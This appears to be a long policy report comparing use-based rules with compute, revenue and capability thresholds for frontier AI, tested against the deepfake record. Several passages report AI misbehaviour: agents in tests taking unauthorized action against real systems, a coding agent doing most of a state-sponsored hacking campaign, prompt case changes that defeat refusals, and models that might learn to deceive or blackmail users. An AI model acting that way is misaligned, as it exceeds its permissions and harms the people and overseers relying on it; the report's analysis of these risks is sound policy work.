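McCann FitzGerald notes that Annex III systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A CV-ranking product that a company installs in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns might therefore never have to comply. Nobody has yet had to meet the high-risk requirements, so there is no enforcement record for judging whether the list covers the right systems.

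### When a list is too wide

American states have tried a looser version of the high-risk list, which has the opposite fault of covering uses that seem trivial. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a job advertisement on social media, which might have needed an impact assessment under the Texas bill HB 1709. The EU deliberately put nearly the same use, targeted job advertising, on its list. The European Commission reasons that people can't apply for jobs they never hear about, and that targeting can exclude people by age or background. The Commission leaves out general advertising about an employer and ads placed according to a website's content. Most of the EU's duties also fall on the targeting system's provider rather than on a shop advertising a job, so whether the use is too trivial to regulate depends partly on who has to comply.

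Texas never passed HB 1709. In 2025 its legislature passed a narrower law, HB 149, which mostly prohibits developing or using AI with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating.

Colorado passed a broad law in May 2024. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", meaning one with a significant effect on someone's access to education, work, loans, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The law exempted ordinary tools such as calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, evidently because the drafters worried about covering trivial uses. But a tool lost the exemption if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and the exemption should have settled whether it was. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took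 effect. The replacement covers automated tools that materially influence such decisions, relies more on notifying the people affected, and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

Colorado's 2024 law was also too narrow to cover deepfakes, because it applied only to decisions about people, and a deepfake doesn't make any. It would not have covered a cloned voice that persuaded a tenant to empty a bank account. But the term "substantial factor" was vague, which made the law wide enough that it could have covered a landlord's spreadsheet with an AI feature for ranking tenants.

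Tightening the vague element can make compliance hard to check. New York City's law on automated hiring tools applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found that 18 had posted the bias audits the law requires. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the researchers couldn't tell those employers from the ones that had decided the law didn't apply to them.

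## Compute, capability and company-size thresholds

New York City's hiring law let employers decide whether it applied to them. Laws on frontier models instead use numerical thresholds, such as the amount of training compute or the developer's annual revenue. These thresholds are only proxies for danger. Some dangerous models fall below them, and many harmless ones will soon exceed them.

### Estimating training compute

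A language model learns from text split into small pieces called tokens. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers commonly estimate the computation with a simple formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

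By this formula, training a voice model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (here, short pieces of encoded sound) would take 6 × 10^9 × 10^11, or 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is about 17,000 times higher, and California's 10^26 is about 170,000 times higher.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but only about a third of California's. The example is realistic, since *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for a Llama 3.1 model of almost the same size.

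Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice model | 1 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 | No | No |
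| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Large language model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The same model with more data | 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The formula describes pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited industry estimates that these later stages used 10% to 20% of total compute, a share many observers expected to grow.

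A compute rule also has to specify whether to count the computation used when one model generates training data for another, when a training run fails halfway and has to restart, or when a model keeps learning after its release. These details don't matter for the voice model, but they could decide whether the law applies to a model near 10^26 operations. Two states with the same threshold could also treat them differently.

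### Who the laws cover

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as test results and the number of users. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because regulators with few staff need a clear cutoff.

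The voice model is so far below this line that it probably isn't even a general-purpose model under the Act. Commission guidelines from July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as a rough minimum for that category, along with the ability to generate language, images or video.

California's SB 53 sets two tiers of duties. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish basic information about it, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the text AGORA reproduces, a large developer must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

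The trigger in New York's RAISE Act originally included a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Maldonado notes that amendments replaced both with California's wording. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois then used the same trigger in SB 315 but added a requirement for yearly independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first in any state.

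| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25, rebuttable | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Can officials designate a model below the line? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
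| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the revenue test, a startup could raise several billion dollars from investors and train one of the world's most capable models, yet avoid the heaviest duties in all three states. If it used the model only internally, it would have little revenue.

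A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven frontier models in May 2026. Maldonado cites the research group Epoch AI, which projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the definition.

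### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from mid-2026, used the states' compute threshold and, according to ArcaMax, their $500 million revenue test. It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because of the override.

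On July 23, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomed the change. The bill's duties increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026), compares three major proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This approach is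 close to the independent monitors that Schiff called promising in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026).

These powers would make the choice of threshold more important, because a company just below it could release a model that the government might have blocked under an approval law, rather than just avoiding some paperwork under a disclosure law. Legislators could keep the threshold current by leaving it out of the statute. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, develop a definition based on capabilities and a process for regularly updating it. This approach is flexible, but it gives developers less warning about whether they will be covered.

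### The list inside SB 53

Although SB 53 uses compute and revenue to decide who has duties, it uses a list to decide what those duties are about. They mostly concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The model must also do one of the following:

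- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list partly covers fraud, because theft includes "theft by false pretense". Criminals could, for example, use cloned voices to call hundreds of thousands of people, pose as relatives in trouble and ask for money.

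| Element | Does the voice fraud meet it? |
|---|---|
| A frontier model materially contributes | Not if the criminals use only a small voice cloner; possibly if a frontier model plans the calls and conducts the conversations |
| Listed conduct | Yes, theft by false pretense |
| No meaningful human oversight | Not if people choose the victims and supervise the calls; possibly if AI agents run everything |
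| More than $1 billion in losses | Only at a scale far beyond any reported so far |
| A single incident | Unclear, since the Act doesn't say whether one campaign with many victims counts |

People reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI in 2025 across all types of crime, and distress calls accounted for only about $5 million of that. Even if the true losses are many times higher, a year of this fraud would probably fall short of the damage minimum, and scam compound operators supervise their work closely. The definition covers risks as well as completed harm, so a developer might have to consider future fraud run entirely by AI agents, but it would not have to consider today's voice fraud.

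The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same list. New York also excludes any loss in share value. If a false bankruptcy announcement in a chief executive's cloned voice wiped $5 billion off the company's market value, that loss would not count.

The most surprising omission is that the Act may not count a cyberattack directed by a person as a catastrophic risk, however many people it kills, because the words about human oversight apply to cyberattacks too. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack other organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. A developer could reasonably argue that those interventions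 were meaningful oversight.

Fraud and hacking are still crimes even if the list omits them. The omission means only that the developer doesn't have to plan for them in its safety framework or report them as catastrophic events.

### From a test result to a decision

SB 53 lets large developers choose their own capability thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, in which the law requires each company to write and publish its own framework. What happens to a dangerous model therefore depends heavily on its developer's framework.

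A company usually starts with a particular harm and sets the threshold at an ability that would make that harm much more likely, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Since nobody can safely test this directly, its researchers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or trials in which novices plan an experiment with the model's help. They also try to get the best performance out of the model, because a capable model can look harmless if the testers use poor prompts or leave its safety training in place. Senior staff then compare the results with the threshold and decide which safeguards the model needs.

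Capability test results are often ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that the model had done so. Under a rule like this, a company that is unsure has to take more precautions.

In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the hacking ability the model showed in tests. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Sexton notes that OpenAI limited access to its latest model for the same reason. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

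Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Caution about an immediate public release therefore had some basis, although the evidence does not show how much harm such a release would have caused.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview seems to have depended more on judgment than on a score set in advance. In 2025, the company's policy had formal thresholds for weapons and for automating AI research, but it treated hacking only as an ability to watch. The laws in California, New York and Illinois gave no official the power to order the restriction.

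### OpenAI and persuasion

Capability thresholds depend on a list of capabilities, and companies can shorten the list. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced it with a version that dropped persuasion and tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

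OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It reserved the new framework for risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Persuasion is hard to fit into that definition because its effects are gradual and difficult to measure.

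This is a reasonable way to focus a safety team, but it replaced a test of the model's capabilities with a rule about customer use. Such a rule doesn't require the company to find out how persuasive a model is before releasing it. That matters for deepfakes, because a false video or call works by persuading someone. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for developers of the most capable models, which, according to Maldonado, still lists harmful manipulation as one of its four systemic risks, but SB 53's list doesn't mention manipulation.

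The old category would not have prevented most deepfakes either, because frontier companies test only their own models, and those tests would not have affected a scammer using a downloaded voice cloner.

### Problems with testing

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to capability triggers mainly because experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They think it unwise to make a law's coverage depend on settling those questions, since much of the law's purpose is to help settle them.

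They also warn that capability triggers discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities. If a law applies only once a developer finds such an ability, the easiest way to avoid the law is not to test for it. This is a serious problem because the public currently learns about these abilities mostly from the companies' own tests.

Under SB 53, compute and revenue determine whether a company is covered, so it can't avoid the law by skipping a test. A covered company must describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities, and New York and California both penalize materially false statements about the risks. But a company could still choose tests that its models are unlikely to fail. A rule like the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4 helps because weak tests make it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities.

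Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for a company's own tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice. The study used a language model to classify the questions and checked the results against 597 that people had labeled. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and another 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

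The zeros are less alarming than they sound because the researchers left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio, a set of biology tests that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. Their six benchmarks also included general-knowledge tests that were not designed to detect a model escaping control. The study is a good reason not to base a legal threshold on popular benchmarks, but it doesn't show that companies fail to test for these abilities privately.

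### What a compute line misses

Compute thresholds made most sense when larger training runs were the main way to improve a model. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

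OpenAI hasn't published the size of o1-mini. A Microsoft paper put it at about 100 billion parameters, but that may be wrong. If it is right, and OpenAI trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, slightly below even the EU's threshold. OpenAI would be a large developer under SB 53, but its safety framework wouldn't have to cover o1-mini, because the law requires the framework to cover only the company's frontier models.

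*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff, describes three ways abilities can grow after a developer has finished training the underlying model.

The first is inference, the computation a model uses while answering. By generating many answers and repeatedly combining them, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model. If the small model was trained on all 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for the Qwen3 family, its pretraining took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of California's threshold, though the estimate excludes the larger models that helped train the small one.

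The second is the system around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to tools for reading and debugging code and found a previously unknown software flaw. Outside groups have built similar systems, and once someone publishes the design, anyone can copy it. The 2025 attack that used Claude Code also depended on software the attackers built around the model.

The third is restricted assets, such as classified data or government expertise. A defense ministry could add its own records of undisclosed software flaws to a commercial model, and its developer could never test the result. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. At that extreme, on a narrow task, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26.

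These examples show that training compute can be a poor guide to ability, but they don't show that small models are generally as dangerous as large ones. The Qwen3 result concerns reasoning benchmarks rather than hacking or biology. Better models also gain more from complex tools, so the most dangerous systems may still be built on models above the threshold. Goemans and colleagues want to add to the regulation of models, not replace it. They suggest that developers ask what a particular kind of attacker could do with a model, given a certain budget and amount of time, because the limit of a model's abilities is increasingly hard to find.

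### Open-weight models

Restricting access to a model works only until someone releases an equally capable one for anyone to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

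If that gap holds, a company that restricts a model because of its hacking ability gives defenders roughly half a year before attackers can download something similar. That may be enough time to fix the most important flaws in widely used software, but it isn't enough for a hospital that updates its computers every few years.

A compute threshold could still require the developer of an open-weight model to test it before release. But a model like Kimi K2, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, was below every compute threshold in the statutes. The laws are also harder to enforce against developers based abroad. New York's law applies to models that operate even partly in the state, but New York would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or customers there, and it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

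### A trigger based on research spending

Regulating the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would avoid most of these measurement problems. Their threshold is $1 billion in spending on advanced AI research, based on either what a developer spent in the previous calendar year or what it plans to spend in the current one. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American companies were at the frontier.

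Such a trigger would cover o1-mini, because the same rules would apply to all of OpenAI's models. It would also cover the startup with investors but no revenue. The law wouldn't have to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A company could instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling.

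The trigger also makes it easier to regulate dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological threats and a weaker model that has that knowledge. If each passed its own test, a regulator who looked only at individual models might miss the danger of combining them.

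One objection is that companies could split their research among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labor law, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue.

They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies behind the frontier. Strict controls on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly by using frontier models for defense.

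Another weakness of the proposal is that spending becomes a worse stand-in for risk as research gets cheaper. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at less than $6 million, excluding earlier research. Private companies also don't have to publish their research budgets, and only they know what they plan to spend. The sample wording also requires the research to have the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with broad abilities comparable to human thinking. A company that spent $2 billion on a system for writing software could argue that its aim was narrower.

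A law could combine the triggers and apply to any company that either spends $1 billion a year on this research or trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept such combinations as possible designs. This law would cover a large company's small models and a small company's large ones. It still wouldn't cover the voice model, which costs too little to develop and uses too little compute to meet either test.

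## Does the deepfake record argue against use-based rules for frontier models?

Deepfake laws seem to offer a warning about frontier models. Legislatures listed the harmful uses they had in mind, people found others, and a frontier model has far more possible uses than a face-swapping app. If that is the right lesson, lawmakers should base duties on what a model can do and stop trying to list what people might do with it. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

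1. Laws that listed particular uses of deepfakes left serious harms uncovered.
2. The lists caused those gaps, rather than free-speech limits, weak enforcement or a decision to rely on general law.
3. The uses of frontier models are harder to foresee than the uses of tools that copy faces and voices.
4. A use missing from the list could do harm too large or too fast for lawmakers to fix the list afterward.
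5. A capability threshold would cover what the list missed, at an acceptable cost.

Some people draw the opposite lesson. In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, Ng (2024) recommended the DEFIANCE Act, the Senate's bill on intimate deepfakes, as a model for protecting people from other harmful AI uses. Ng liked that it targets people who make or share these images with any tool, even Microsoft Paint, rather than the developers of general-purpose models.

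### Which gaps the lists caused

Serious harms fell outside the lists of prohibited uses. Deepfake laws gave little help to women whose photos Grok's users had altered to show them in string bikinis, or to Senator Ossoff when a rival's campaign faked a speech by him. It is harder to say whether the lists were to blame. That depends partly on whether a broader deepfake law would have helped, and whether a legislature could have passed one that survived in court.

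| Harm | Kind of gap | Would a broader deepfake law have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake recording of a candidate's voice in Texas | Scope | Yes; Minnesota's law already covers sound |
| Unlabeled fake of a Louisiana candidate for Congress | Scope | Yes |
| Fake political video a year before the vote | Scope | Yes, but a longer period is harder to defend in court |
| Clothed sexualized image of a real woman | Scope | Yes, but broad wording invites a vagueness challenge, and Congress seems to prefer a line at nudity |
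| Intimate fake that its maker keeps private | Scope | Yes, at some cost to privacy |
| Senator's face in a fake investment advertisement | Enforcement | No; the scam is already wire fraud |
| Cloned voice that persuades a bank customer to send money | Remedy | No, unless it put duties on banks |

Only the gaps in the Texas and Louisiana laws came purely from wording. Both the list of prohibited uses and free-speech law contributed to the gaps for early political videos and clothed images. For fraud, which probably cost victims the most money, the list hardly mattered. The claim that lists caused the gaps is therefore about half right.

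Free-speech limits also make deepfake laws a poor guide to rules for frontier models. Drafters have to keep a ban on fake videos of politicians narrow because it restricts political speech, but they can write a broad ban on using AI to break into a hospital's network because it mostly restricts conduct. Duties on developers also carry some constitutional risk, since a duty to disclose can count as compelled speech. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that courts are more likely to uphold such a duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not undue.

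Ng's example, the DEFIANCE Act, has held up only in part. Its technology-neutral wording would cover image generators that nobody had built in 2024, an advantage over a law that names a technique. But the bill would not cover most of the bikini pictures, and it still isn't law.

### Foreseeing the uses of a general model

Deepfake tools only copy faces and voices, and people mostly misuse them in old ways, to lie about someone, steal by posing as someone, or humiliate someone. Legislators still left gaps in deepfake laws. Frontier models will probably be much harder to cover with use-based rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect them to open up new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity, which generalist legislators are badly placed to predict. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, quoted by openparliament.ca, said that nobody could count all the uses of ChatGPT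 and that, at least for the more extreme risks, regulating such a model use by use was a "losing game of whac-a-mole".

The deepfake laws are weak evidence against use-based rules. Their gaps came mostly from careless or cautious wording, and rarely from a lack of foresight. Fake audio recordings and fakes of candidates for Congress, for example, were easy to predict. A legislature could be just as careless in wording a rule based on a threshold.

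A better test is to imagine that a legislature in 2021 had asked experts to list the dangerous uses of AI in 2026. They would probably have named biased hiring software, facial recognition, deepfakes, voice fraud, autonomous weapons and automated hacking, all familiar worries by 2021. As a list of harms, that holds up well.

They would have done worse at predicting how the harms would happen. Few would have described a chatbot that undressed women in public replies on a social network, or a coding agent that did most of the work in a state-sponsored hacking campaign. They might also have missed harms that don't involve a use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes reports from July 2026 in which AI agents that researchers were testing took unauthorized action against real systems and people. The UK's AI Security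 Institute recorded 19 such events in ten rounds of tests.

An entry such as "breaking into computers" would have stayed relevant longer than one naming a type of product. But it would have added little, because breaking into computers was already a crime. The 2021 experts could not have worked out which company should test which system for hacking ability, or when. The European Commission's draft AI Act of that year had this problem with general-purpose models.

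Experts choosing thresholds in 2021 might not have done better. A compute threshold set just above GPT-3, the best-known large language model of the time, would now cover a Qwen3 model small enough to run on a laptop. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives two more examples of rules that aged quickly. Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and personal computers soon made most of the law irrelevant. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months DeepSeek built a leading model whose final training run cost a small fraction of that.

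Capability tests require foresight too. Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that a regulator relying on them would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. Stoica, a computer scientist who has co-founded several AI and data companies, wants regulators to keep watching how systems behave after release.

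Safety tests can also mislead. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to a prompt, such as switching from lower to upper case, could make a model comply with a dangerous request it had refused. The study measured whether models refuse, not what they can do, so it casts more doubt on safeguards than on capability thresholds. It still matters for thresholds, because a company that finds a dangerous ability usually releases the model with safeguards.

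Stoica's objection is fair, but a developer who tests for catastrophic risks only needs to check a fairly short list of abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, rather than predict millions of uses. Each ability covers many uses that nobody has thought of, which is an advantage over a list of uses. The list of abilities can still be wrong. OpenAI, for example, decided to stop tracking persuasion, which may turn out to be a mistake.

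### When an amendment comes too late

The FCC took 18 days to bring AI voices under an old law, and the EU took about eleven months to ban systems that make intimate deepfakes. Each delay hurt people, and a new law can't undo that harm. But lawmakers could see the harm growing and respond before it reached most potential victims.

An engineered virus might not allow that. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an essay addressed to Britain's Labour party, argues that attackers have the easier job here. Someone whose virus fails can try again, while people remain exposed if a vaccine doesn't work at once. Even some critics of thresholds accept the point. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, generally want rules based on applications and consequences. They would allow rules based on technical properties only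 if three conditions hold:

- rules that ignore the technology are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question;
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology;
- the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

They consider catastrophic misuse a candidate, and compare it with nuclear safety, where waiting for a disaster before acting makes no sense.

For this concern, however, the important question is whether anyone has a duty to act before people die, not whether the list is missing entries. Releasing a deadly virus is already a crime, so adding "using AI to release a deadly virus" to a statute would change very little. Even a complete list would mostly let prosecutors act after the deaths.

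Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that releasing a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public without warning would probably have been legal in the United States, even though it might have caused significant harm. Anthropic chose to hold the model back. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. They found that prohibitions there concern what a person or company does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, which they say delays enforcement until harm has occurred. Outside the EU, none of the 20 requires a model's developer to evaluate it.

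Use-based rules can be preventive. The EU's high-risk requirements are due to apply before a company sells a listed system, and its ban on making intimate deepfakes requires safeguards in advance. Such rules work best when one company builds a product for one purpose, and badly when a general model has the dangerous ability but the regulator sees only one product built on it. A health regulator inspecting an appointment-booking assistant, for example, has no reason to check whether the underlying model can write malware.

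Some dangers, such as a model that learns during training to deceive people, don't arise from any use that a regulator could list. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that customers would be unlikely to detect this, and that if the model tried to blackmail or defraud them, a rule about how they use it would regulate the victims. This is a convincing argument against relying on use-based rules for such dangers, but it doesn't draw on the deepfake record.

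### What a threshold would have caught

Frontier thresholds would have been less effective against deepfakes than lists of prohibited uses were. Typical voice cloners fall far below the compute thresholds in the statutes, and a test for hacking or biological weapons capabilities would not flag them.

Grok is a partial exception because xAI is a large developer with its own frontier models, so a developer-based trigger could cover it. But the duties in the state laws concern a list of catastrophes, and like any list, it can leave things out. xAI could fulfill every duty and still let users edit photos of strangers to make them appear undressed.

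A capability-based rule doesn't have to depend on whether a model is at the frontier. Suppose legislators in 2019 had restricted the ability to copy a real person's face or voice, whatever the purpose and however small the model. On paper, this would have covered nearly every harm in the deepfake record, including the bikini edits, the Ossoff video, the fake investment advertisement and the live call to a bank, without anyone having to foresee them.

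Restricting the technology itself would have done a lot of harm. Film studios couldn't have matched actors' lips to translated dialogue, people losing their speech to illness couldn't have kept a copy of their own voice, and satirists would have lost a useful tool. Face-swapping software was already free to download in 2019 and ran on home computers, so many dishonest users would have carried on after honest companies stopped. Within a few years, general image generators could produce likenesses of real people without being designed to, so the restriction would have applied to all image generation unless courts or legislators narrowed it.

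If a 2019 law had defined the ability by its technique, for example as "neural network face swaps," it would also have encouraged people to switch to techniques it didn't cover. Wang and colleagues describe a similar shift after the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also change a plant's genes but fell outside the rule and may be no safer.

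Legislators could have chosen a milder rule than a ban, such as the consent prompts China later required. X would then have had to prompt Grok's users to get permission from the women in the photos. Some users would have lied about having permission, but others might have stopped.

The 2019 example suggests that restricting a capability makes most sense when it has few innocent uses. That is true of an app built to undress people in photos, but not of voice cloning. It is probably also true of detailed help with making a virus more contagious, since the few scientists with a good reason to ask could get supervised access. Hacking ability is a hard case because network owners need the same skills to find and fix flaws that attackers use to break in.

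A threshold's drawbacks are therefore acceptable for some capabilities and not for others. Its usefulness also varies by capability, and the deepfake record contains no example of a frontier threshold preventing a harm that a list of prohibited uses had missed.

### The case for regulating uses

Advocates of use-based rules argue that a model's risk depends on the context in which it is used. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare a large pickup truck moving at 10 miles an hour under a careful driver with a small Fiat that a teenager drives at 90. The Fiat is more dangerous even though the truck is more powerful. Similarly, a small model that makes medical decisions may do more harm than a huge one confined to a laboratory.

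In Ng's example of fake product reviews, a genuine customer and a spammer can send a chatbot exactly the same request for help with a review. No safeguard in the model could tell them apart, so the law has to deal with the person who posts the fake review. Voice cloning is similar, since an audiobook publisher and a scammer may both want a warm, believable voice.

Supporters of use-based rules also argue that institutions already exist to enforce them. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm a16z, points to existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair business practices, none of which exempts AI. Perault would rather spend money on training prosecutors than on new rules for models. In health care, Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* cites HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which governs how AI tools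 handle patients' data even though Congress passed it long before such tools were common. A post from the think tank AEI (2025) goes further and argues that neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such.

The deepfake record supports this argument for fraud, where general law covered nearly everything but too few people were arrested. It doesn't support the argument for cases where someone copies a person's image or voice without taking their money, because institutions can't enforce a prohibition that doesn't exist.

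Advocates also say that rules for models burden harmless uses. Perault notes that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance and a startup can't, and he compares model rules to regulating the manufacture of hammers because someone might use one to hit a person. Frazier and Reddie add that a compute threshold could slow useful work such as climate modeling. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a January 2026 podcast from a16z, contends that rules on development are also easy to get around and that uncertainty about them discourages open-source releases. The firm invests in AI startups, so it has a stake in how AI is regulated, but a low or outdated threshold could have these effects.

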